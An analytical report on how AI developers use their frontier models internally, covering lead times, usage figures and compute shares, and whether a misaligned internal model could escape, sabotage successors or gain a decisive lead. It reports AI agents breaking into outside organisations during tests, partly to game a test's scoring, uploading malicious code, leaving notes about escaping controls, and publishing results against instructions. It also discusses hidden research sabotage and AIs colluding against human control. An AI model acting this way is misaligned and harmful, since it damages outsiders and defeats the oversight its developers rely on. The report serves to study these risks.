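| Control of the system | Limited permissions through a metered interface | Staff may change instructions and connected tools, and AI systems may call other AI systems |
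| Type of work | Services for customers, with little access to sensitive data | Research automation, analysis of user data and business strategy |
| Change over time | Stable versions that customers can rely on | Continuous changes, with one system sometimes becoming many variants |
| Pressure to fix faults | Public criticism often leads to improvements | No accountability to outsiders |

The difference in safeguards partly reflects who uses the system. A company knows its employees and may accept risks with them that it would not accept with anonymous external users. But Kwon and Casper warn that an employee with the right permissions could direct an internal system towards a harmful goal, deliberately or through a badly written instruction.

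A company can also give its AI access to the data of people who never chose that AI. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Elon Musk, who controls both the AI developer xAI and the social network X, that the model Grok would read every post and watch every video to match them with users. People who post on X are choosing a social network rather than an AI supplier, so the availability of rival chatbots does little to limit what Grok can read.

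Kwon and Casper's comparison describes what internal deployment allows, not what developers do. Much of it says that a system "may" or "can" have a permission. They support some points better than others. For the use of helpful-only models, they cite a published OpenAI test. For the general claim that internal systems have privileged access and fewer safeguards, they cite *AI Behind Closed Doors*, so the agreement between the two works on that claim isn't independent confirmation.

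### Ceilings and influences

The premises support only the claim that vendor fragmentation sets no ceiling on internal access, meaning a limit that holds whatever a company's managers decide. They do not support the stronger claim that competition has no influence on internal access, because competition could still affect what managers decide. The price of petrol, for example, sets no maximum on how far people may drive, but they drive less when it rises.

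The stronger claim also conflicts with the usual explanation of why internal access may be deep. Stix and colleagues expect developers to automate research partly because the leading company may pull further ahead of its rivals. Kwon and Casper also appeal to competitive advantage. Both explanations imply that competition affects internal access, though by expanding it. Customers who punish a careless developer could give it a reason to restrict that access.

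Fragmentation can also reduce how much there is to access inside each developer. In the invented market, a vendor has half as many customers when there are ten vendors as when there are five, so it would probably earn less, own fewer computers and hold less customer data. A model that does 95% of the agent work in a smaller company can reach less in total, even though its share of the work is the same. The effect is weaker when investors supply the money, since a developer may then buy enormous computing power before it has many customers.

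Coase's theory allows for such influences. Firms direct their own resources, but they operate within a market, so a manager can buy a service from outside if organising the work internally costs too much. Management costs also tend to rise as a firm takes on more activities, because its managers make more mistakes and use resources less well. An AI developer could reach a point where checking one more agent costs more than the agent's work is worth.

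New technology can move that point in either direction. Coase thought that better management techniques would make firms larger, but he noted that an invention such as the telephone could also make it cheaper to buy from others. AI agents might do both, by helping managers supervise more work and helping companies find suppliers and negotiate with them. His theory therefore does not predict how much work a developer will keep for its own model.

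More than fifty years later, Coase (1991) repeated in his Nobel Prize lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, that a firm can continue only if it coordinates its work at a lower cost than the market or another firm could. Competition therefore determines how much economic activity firms plan internally and how much they leave to markets. By this reasoning, an AI developer that wastes money on its own agents will lose ground to one that does not.

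That test measures only the firm's own losses. METR argues that internal use of a powerful model can create externalities, or harms to people outside the company. Competition may therefore discourage access that is unprofitable, but not access that is profitable and dangerous to others. If an agent with control of a training cluster saves its developer a year of research, a rival's lower prices give the developer no reason to take that control away.

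## How early and how heavily developers use their best models themselves

A developer's staff may get a new model before customers do but use it little, or use it heavily only once customers have it too. The public evidence on how early and how heavily staff use new models comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which chose what to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

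### Internal lead times

The internal lead time runs from when a developer's staff begin using a model regularly to when the model is released. Release dates are public, but developers seldom announce when regular use began. Most of the figures below are therefore minimums, counted from the earliest public sign that the company was working with the model.

| Model | Earliest sign of internal work | Release to outsiders | Internal lead time |
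|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About six months before release | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | At least six weeks before its announcement | April 2026, to selected partners only | At least 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Training experiments by early August 2026 | Early September 2026 | Undisclosed, probably at least 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model of May 2026 | About mid-May 2026 | None by late July 2026 | At least 10 weeks |
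| OpenAI's "next-generation" model | 8 September 2026 | Apparently none by 24 November 2026 | At least 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's "research" version of Claude | Undisclosed | None by 24 November 2026 | Unknown |

GPT-4 is mainly of historical interest. OpenAI spent about six months before release testing the model and adjusting its behaviour, which is different from staff relying on it for their own work. Models at that time could also do less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes employees copying short pieces of code from a chatbot between 2023 and 2025, and dates agents that edit entire files to 2025 and 2026. A 2026 model can therefore do far more work for staff in six weeks than GPT-4 could in six months.

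Anthropic's staff made real use of Claude Mythos Preview during its internal deployment, which lasted at least six weeks. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the month before the announcement, with the median respondent estimating that the model raised their output to about four times its usual level. These estimates are a poor measure of productivity, but Anthropic probably would not have asked for them unless many of its researchers had been working with the model.

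The end of a lead time can be as hard to determine as its start. The six weeks end at the April announcement, but only selected partners gained access then. Anthropic still separates its customers this way. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, as two variants of one underlying model, with Mythos available only to vetted organisations.

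OpenAI has not said when its staff began using GPT-6 Astra. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's 6 September post about AI agents in its research organisation, shows training experiments with Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August, about four to six weeks before the release. OpenAI could have run these experiments before its staff relied on the model, so the post does not show when regular use began.

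One employee's remark suggests that OpenAI benefited from using Astra before its general release. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote on 5 September that "Astra was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". The newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post. Sottiaux added that productivity had risen so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months.

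Sottiaux was praising a product that had just gone on sale, and he gave no measurements. His remark is better evidence of motive than of productivity, because it shows that a senior employee saw commercial value in having a model that rivals lacked. OpenAI still gave up that advantage when it released Astra.

The mathematics models show that a developer may still be using a better model than its customers have, even just after a release. On 8 September, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced what it called a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Liberty, the company credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", with about 10,000 agents running at once.

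Mills, writing on 24 November, mentions a still unreleased OpenAI model that helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. If this is the September model, it had been in internal use for at least 11 weeks. Mills also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates back more than 150 years. An unreleased "research" version of Claude helped with the proof. The time between internal use and release does not depend on whether the proofs are correct.

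Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that an earlier unreleased OpenAI mathematics model made headlines in May 2026, and that in July OpenAI disclosed an incident involving it that had happened at least ten weeks earlier. By the time it disclosed the incident, the company had withdrawn the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use.

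These six models are not a fair sample. Outsiders heard about the unreleased ones because those models had solved a famous problem or caused alarm. A routine update that staff tried for two days before its release would leave no public trace, so typical lead times may be shorter than those in the table. Also, the use of a model in one mathematical project doesn't necessarily mean that the whole company relied on it.

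### The debate about keeping models internal

If a developer never releases a model, its lead time never ends. Mills reports in Axios that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and in the wider research community are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether companies should train new models at all.

Mills's unnamed sources, more than two dozen of them, told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. With that many sources, the debate is probably real. But readers cannot tell how senior the sources are, which models they have used or why they spoke to a journalist, and "far more powerful" is a judgement unsupported by any measurement.

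In their replies, the companies did not announce a policy of keeping models internal. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Delaying training postpones staff use as well as release, while a delay just before release gives staff a longer lead over the public if they keep using the model in the meantime.

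Some people see a compromise in which companies keep their best models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. A pharmaceutical company might then buy the results of a drug search without ever instructing the model that ran it. Customers could still compare rival suppliers' results but would have less chance to examine the models.

### Frequent releases

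Lead times would shrink if developers released each improvement as soon as it was ready, and releases have become frequent. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so an improvement that goes into the next release may stay private for only a couple of months.

However, frequent releases do not guarantee a short delay, because a developer can release models often and still start using each one long before releasing it. OpenAI's next-generation model was in use at the company within days of Astra's release, so even a customer who adopted every new version on its first day would have been behind OpenAI's staff.

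A developer's best model is sometimes on sale. According to Anthropic, this was true of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but only briefly, because research staff were using Mythos Preview by March.

The claim that developers use their best models first is therefore well supported for Anthropic and OpenAI during most of 2026, with known leads of several weeks to a few months. There is much less public evidence about Google, Meta and xAI. Liberty supposes they may also have good unreleased models, but gives no dates.

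### Developers' own measures of use

There is more evidence on how heavily developers use their own models, but it is harder to interpret because each developer picks its own measure and no outsider has checked most of the results.

| Developer | What the figure counts | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent-workdays for every human workday in the research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 |
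| OpenAI | Daily model use by the median researcher, at customer prices | Mid-August 2026 | Over $600 |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | 26% |
| Anthropic | Agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform | August 2026 | About 30,000 |
| Anthropic | Hours of agents that employees direct, for every employee hour | August 2026 | 6 |
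| Google | Share of new code that AI systems generated | 2024 | Over 25% |

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays thus amount to 24.8 hours, about the same as each person in the research organisation keeping one agent running day and night. Before June 2026, total agent time was below total human time. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Fortune (2026) repeated the ratio but took it from OpenAI, so the article is not an independent check.

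OpenAI also disclosed, according to Transformer, that the share of its computing power that went to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share could still be small. It must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and the increase could have taken it from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is a share of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared codebase, so it does not measure how much of the work Claude does. An engineer may spend a morning deciding on a ten-line change, while Claude writes a thousand lines of routine tests in minutes.

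The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic built using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the company's AI research and development was at AL3 or AL4 in August, so most of it involved close human direction. Claude led less than 1% of this work in February.

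Anthropic compiled the index from internal records that outsiders cannot inspect, such as Slack messages. The index is also a prototype, and distinguishing "collaborates" from "leads" requires judgment.

The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on one platform at any one time in August, and that agents made more than a billion decisions during the month. No employee could have read all of those decisions as they happened. If they were all made there, the platform averaged about 45 decisions an hour for each running agent, or one every 80 seconds.

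*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents, which work under an employee's direction, ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Agents had also spread well beyond research. Salespeople were closing more deals, and the company was processing more contracts per person. Anthropic published the study, so this is again the company's own account.

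The oldest figure comes from a 2024 report, cited in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, that AI systems had generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Coding agents have changed so much since then that the figure shows little about Google's current practice.

These numbers cannot be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI's 3.1 covers its research organisation, while Anthropic's 6 covers the whole company but leaves out agents that run without an employee's direction. Hours are also a poor measure of output, since a slower agent records more hours for the same job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data may not reflect real automation of AI research, and proposes measures for companies to track, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers.

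### Use of the best model

Most of the figures also combine use of old and new models. An agent-workday counts the same whether the agent runs on an unreleased frontier model or on a product anyone can buy. Heavy internal use of AI is therefore weaker evidence that a developer uses its best model heavily.

OpenAI's post contains a clue about the proportion. On 7 August the company restricted the use of Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in one set of training workloads fell by 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up about 85% of the fall. If *A* is Astra's allocation before the restriction and *O* is that of the other models, then

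$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad O \approx 2.9\,A .$$

Astra-class models thus accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used in those workloads, about a month before release. The figure covers training experiments, not everyday coding, and OpenAI had already tightened its controls in July, so the share might have been different in an ordinary week. It still shows that researchers had plenty of uses for models other than the best one.

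### Work that still needs people

The agents also rely on people more than one would expect from the hours they work. OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input. If the six agent hours per employee hour include this waiting, agents actively work for only 1.2 hours per employee hour. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

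METR, an outside assessor, had access to Anthropic's staff and unpublished results between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's researchers used the company's models mainly as assistants and not as replacements. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, according to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report on the study in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular. METR warned that readers must trust its judgement more than usual.

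Agents that need human help can finish less by themselves, but they keep their access permissions even while waiting for an answer. Human approval may also offer little protection if employees approve work without reading it because there is too much to read.

### Spending per researcher and per employee

According to OpenAI, its median researcher uses $600 worth of AI a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 a year, which can be roughly compared with customers' use.

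The average must be higher, because a minority of researchers use far more than the rest. The researcher at the 90th percentile uses over $7,000 a day, so everyone in the top tenth uses at least that much. The next 40% use at least $600. Even if the bottom half used nothing, the average would be more than

$$0.1 \times 7{,}000 + 0.4 \times 600 = 940$$

dollars a day, or $235,000 a year.

The large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models and expected that to reach $11.6 million. More than half had over 10,000 employees. For a company with exactly 10,000, the average spending would be $700 per employee and the expected spending $1,160. The median OpenAI researcher's $150,000 is 214 times the first figure and 129 times the second.

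Most of this gap arises because the two figures average over different groups of people. OpenAI counts only its research organisation, where almost everyone has a use for a coding agent. The figure for the large companies covers all employees, including cashiers, drivers and others who may never use an AI product. If 500 software developers accounted for all the language-model spending in the company of 10,000, spending per developer would be $14,000 at present and $23,200 at the expected level, and the gap would shrink to a factor of about 6 to 11.

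The amounts of money also measure different things. The large companies reported their spending in a survey published in January 2026, before much of the year's growth, and they spent nearly $6 million more on AI applications. OpenAI valued its researchers' use at API prices, the metered rates it charges customers for access through their own software, though it does not pay those prices itself.

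Running the models probably costs much less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's costs were similar, $600 of use would cost it about $90. But a developer short of computing power may have to turn customers away when its own staff use more, so the price can be a better measure of what it gives up. According to Anthropic's filing, customer demand exceeds its available computing power.

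Compared with customers, AI researchers are extremely heavy users. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that about 250 organisations spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic. At an average of $235,000 each, 43 OpenAI researchers would use about $10 million.

### How developers divide their computing power

The latest detailed estimate of how a developer divides its computing power also draws on the filing Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, compared with at most 44% a year earlier, and up to about 7% went to free access. At least 66%, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and internal use.

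The 66% does not show that Anthropic's staff use Claude more than its customers do. It combines training new models with running existing ones, and training alone could account for most of it. Anthropic does not disclose how much goes to its own agents. Tom's Hardware had to estimate parts of the breakdown, and the figures measure money, which may not match the number of chips or hours.

Customers' share of Anthropic's computing power may also have risen again since June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than in the first half of the year. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, more than half its total computing bill for the first half. It buys such capacity when demand exceeds what it has reserved.

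In total, customers very probably use Claude far more than Anthropic does. At customer prices, Anthropic's own use would match its third-quarter revenue only if about 39,000 employees each used $7,000 worth of Claude every working day. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's researchers reach that level. This comparison leaves out agents that run without an employee's direction, and it applies OpenAI's usage patterns to Anthropic. Still, nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and one company would struggle to use as much as all of them combined.

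At least one developer also buys a large part of its AI from a rival. Liberty cites a New York Times report that Meta, which trains its own frontier models, spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Meta's heavy use of AI therefore includes a rival's models as well as its own.

### What use reveals about permissions

Hours, dollars and lines of code do not measure how much access an agent has. An agent that runs for thousands of hours in a sealed test environment has less access than one that holds an administrator's password for a minute.

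OpenAI's researchers use agents to fix faults in research infrastructure and monitor training runs, so the agents must at least be able to read those systems' records. One OpenAI team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers, and a main internal channel for technical support has become quieter. Wilmers and colleagues write that Anthropic's agents take part in Slack conversations and schedule meetings. According to Liberty, hundreds and sometimes thousands of agents maintain the company's code every day.

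Such tasks require access to many parts of a company, but agents can be given very different permissions for the same task. An agent that repairs a training system might change the live system directly or only propose a change for an engineer to approve. Public accounts rarely specify which. They also don't specify how many agents can start a large training run, read customers' conversations, alter the software that monitors the agents or open the files that contain a model's weights.

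Anthropic's monitoring figures do not fill this gap. The company screens every agent action on its main platform and blocked about one in 47,000 in August. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything forbidden, that the rules forbid little, or that the monitor misses some forbidden actions. Anthropic also states that no measured area of its research has reached full autonomy, but this describes how people and agents divide the work, and an agent may hold permissions that its usual work does not require.

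Discussing the risk reports that developers file privately in California, Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer, "There's no way to know from the outside."

Whether developers use their models "most heavily" thus depends on how use is measured. OpenAI's researchers almost certainly use far more AI per person than employees of an ordinary large company, even allowing generously for the different denominators, and Anthropic's agent counts suggest the same pattern. Customers very probably use more in total than developers do. Depth of access matters most to the argument about internal deployment, but the public figures cannot establish whether a developer's agents have wider permissions than those of its most trusting customer.

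## Whether access inside one company matters when other companies use different models

A misaligned model with access to everything its developer owned could read every file, change any program and start any training run, but it would have no access to a bank or hospital that had not let it in. A critic can object that one developer is a tiny part of the economy, so a system confined to that company remains far from general control. General control means enough power over other people and organisations that they can no longer stop the system.

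In the hypothetical market with five vendors, a developer's own agent work was one unit out of 105, which supports this small-share objection. The real fraction is probably much smaller, since nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic alone.

Other companies would also be using rivals' models. A bank might use one supplier's model to look for fraud and another's to look for break-ins, and the misaligned model would have trained neither. The misaligned model's developer would still need chips, electricity and permission to build data centres. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a press report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

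Being very capable does not automatically give an AI system control, either. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in his newsletter Noahpinion that AI now beats people at most mental tasks, yet the world "remains much the same". This counts against the idea that a very capable system takes over as soon as it exists, but it is weak evidence about the next ten years because it covers a short period.

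The objection doesn't cover lesser harms. A model that destroyed its developer's data or leaked its own weights would do serious damage even if it controlled nothing else. The objection also depends on two assumptions that could be wrong: that the effects of internal use stay inside the company, and that the company stays roughly as powerful as its rivals.

### Influence on successor models

The effects of internal use would not stay inside the company if a misaligned model corrupted a successor that customers then bought. For this successor sabotage to cause harm, six things have to happen:

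1. The earlier model contributes something its successor depends on, such as training code, data, tests or experimental results.
2. The contribution contains a fault that serves the earlier model's aims.
3. The fault gets past the people or systems that review the contribution.
4. The fault survives the rest of training and changes how the successor behaves.
5. The successor passes the developer's tests and goes on sale.
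6. Customers give it enough access for the changed behaviour to do harm.

Public evidence is strong only for the first step, since Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. In an incident that Transformer cites from Reuters, an OpenAI model in internal use left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting free of the company's controls. This is perhaps the closest thing to a documented attempt at the remaining steps. For the notes to have any effect, a later model would have had to find them and act on them, and leaving a note is much easier than changing what a successor learns.

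Sabotage of research could be hard to recognise. A capable model might adjust a few figures, leave out inconvenient results or steer researchers towards ideas that lead nowhere. Transformer compares this to the tobacco industry's decades of misleading studies. Researchers run experiments because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell a false result from a disappointing one. Even a model that isn't hostile may try to reduce oversight or prevent updates if it has to keep running to finish its instructions.

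A misaligned model might not want a more capable successor. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is much less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume. Like its developer, a model that helped build a stronger system could find that the system did not share its aims. But staff assign the research, so an unwilling model might deliberately do poor work or try to give the successor its own aims. Such reluctance makes runaway improvement less likely but sabotage somewhat more likely.

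Review can interrupt an earlier model's influence on a later one at several points. Engineers can read a change before they merge it, or repeat an important experiment with different tools. They can train two small models, one with the earlier model's data and one without, and compare their behavior. People who did not use the earlier model can write the final tests.

These checks protect the successor best when they are independent. If code review and the final tests each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one fault in a hundred gets past both. But as many as one in ten may get through if the earlier model helped with both checks and can hide the same faults from each. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes an extreme case, in which a developer replaces its safety researchers with an AI system without knowing that the system is scheming, or secretly pursuing misaligned aims.

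A model that works on thousands of changes also has many chances to plant a fault. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 63% of the time. But the model would risk exposure, because code review alone would catch about 90 of those attempts. That should alert the developer if its staff recognise the faults as deliberate. However, a planted fault can look like an ordinary bug, and an engineer may fix it without suspecting the model.

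Kwon and Casper doubt that any single checkpoint is enough once a system can call other AI systems, change the code those systems depend on and start training runs. Two changes that look harmless separately may be harmful together. Tests before release also have gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures the company's existing tests had missed.

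The small-share objection wrongly assumes that a problem inside one developer stays there, but it is right that the damage would be limited. A fault in a developer's next model would reach that developer's customers. With five equal vendors, it would affect systems that do 20% of outside work, while the other 80% would be done by models with different development histories. The permissions customers grant would also limit what the faulty model could do, although the developer's good reputation might lead them to grant broader permissions.

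Developers' models are not completely separate, however. Meta is reportedly a heavy user of Claude, so a fault in Claude could affect code that Meta uses for its own AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* mentions accusations that Chinese companies have copied American models' abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation might also pass faults from one company's model to another's, but only faults that show in the answers.

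### From inside a developer to outside it

A misaligned model may not have to wait for a successor to reach systems outside the company. Some of a developer's computers connect to the internet, code-sharing sites and suppliers, and a capable agent may use those connections to get out without permission. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the danger is like that of an aeroplane on a test flight crashing onto people on the ground.

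Several incidents that became public in July 2026 show that this can happen. Most of them arose in tests and not in everyday work.

| Incident | When it happened | Setting | Effect outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | July 2026 | A cyber test with safeguards removed | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April 2026 | Supposedly sealed test environments | Break-ins at three organisations |
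| OpenAI's mathematics model of May 2026 | By mid-May 2026 | Limited internal use | Publication of test results against instructions |

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and tools, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack during a test of their cyber abilities. According to the Center for AI Safety, the models were on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. They also broke into other companies. METR found in an August investigation that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

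The Center for AI Safety describes the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better result on the test, and nothing suggests they were seeking power over Hugging Face. They were still misaligned in the ordinary sense, because nobody had asked them to attack anyone.

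OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for this test, so the attack shows what they could and would do in those conditions, but not how often an employee's coding agent would behave the same way. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so the danger came partly from abilities that customers could buy, although they got the model with its guardrails in place.

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from test environments it had believed to be sealed, in one case as early as April. One model tried to obtain money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. These cases also provide little evidence about everyday internal use, but they show that a developer can overlook its own models' effects on outsiders for about three months.

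The evidence from internal use is less dramatic. The failures OpenAI disclosed on 20 July involved its mathematics model of May 2026, which it had trained for long tasks. Because such models persist at a task, they have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Transformer describes one case in which the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The harm was small, but the incident is better evidence than the Hugging Face attack of what can happen when staff use a model for work.

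Dividing customers among vendors does little to prevent break-ins, because an attacker can also target companies that are not customers. Many companies use the models and tools on Hugging Face's platform, so an attack there could spread further than an attack on an ordinary company with the same number of employees.

Even so, the models in these incidents were far from having general control. The Center for AI Safety says that the damage appears to have been limited, and the known victims are a handful of organisations. Hugging Face itself detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI said anything, which is the kind of outside resistance the objection predicts. That resistance was less evident in Anthropic's cases, which were discovered because Anthropic looked for them.

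### The argument for a decisive lead

The small-share objection would fail if internal use made one developer far more capable than everyone else. Its rivals would still have most customers, but their models might be too weak to counter the leader's. The leader would then have a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to overcome all opposition.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes how this might begin. Only a few thousand people do research on frontier AI. Developers can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel, so automating the research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These systems would help build better successors, which would do the next round of research faster. The paper calls the result an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months or less.

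The paper appeared in September 2026, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who signed in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom, the authors warn that a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state. They also accept that scarce hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns to research might slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

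A small lead in time could become a large lead in capability if AI research is automated. Suppose models improve by one unit a month and a rival is three months behind, so the leader is three units ahead. If automated research then makes the leader ten times faster, it gains 30 units in the three months before its rival reaches the same stage. The rival then speeds up too, but it stays 30 units behind. Ajeya Cotra makes this argument in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence and thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months would end up with vastly more powerful AI than its competitors.

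Cotra also questions whether rivals' systems would resist a misaligned one. Similar training might give several of them reasons to undermine human control, and they could cooperate against the people they work for even if their aims differed. This is speculative, but it shows that using different models protects people only if at least some of them are trustworthy.

### How strong the feedback is

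Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, have tried to quantify the loop. They ask when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more researchers or computing power. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because if each new idea is much harder to find than the last, progress may still slow even with a vast number of automated researchers, only less quickly.

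Their simplest version of the condition multiplies three quantities:

$$r \times s \times c > 1 .$$

The return to research, *r*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. The second quantity, *s*, is the proportional rise in research effort when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The third, *c*, measures how strongly the index responds to better algorithms.

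Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because older estimates have both efficiency and research effort tripling each year. They set *c* at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition then requires

$$s > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15 .$$

For the loop to keep itself going, a one-point improvement must therefore raise research effort by about 15%, which is enough to produce another one-point improvement in the long run.

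They estimate that the real figure has been at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had raised their output fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, this gives

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 0.09 .$$

At 9% a point, a one-point gain would lead to a further gain of only about 0.56 points, then a smaller one, and the effect would fade unless the company added people or computers. To reach 15% a point, the staff would have needed to become more than nine times as productive over the same period.

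The true figure could well be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a person who works four times as fast does not produce four times as much research. If total research effort had doubled over the 16 points, it would have risen by 4.4% per point, and the feedback would have to be about three and a half times stronger to sustain itself.

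Other assumptions make acceleration more likely. Averaging over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has probably been rising. They cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

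The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below their 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing much faster than it used to because developers now run so many agents, and this would raise the threshold. The calculation also combines a survey about one model, Mythos Preview, with the index score of another, Opus 4.8.

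The estimate is therefore a weak reason to doubt that progress was already sustaining its own acceleration in 2026. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration in an earlier version "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other reviews of the evidence also reach different conclusions. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI R&D. The two views are compatible because Todd describes recent progress, while Eth and Davidson describe what might follow automation.

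Forecasts vary for a similar reason. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong records 8%, that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. A system might do that without making progress three times as fast, so the forecasts conflict less than they appear to.

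### Where the feedback could stall

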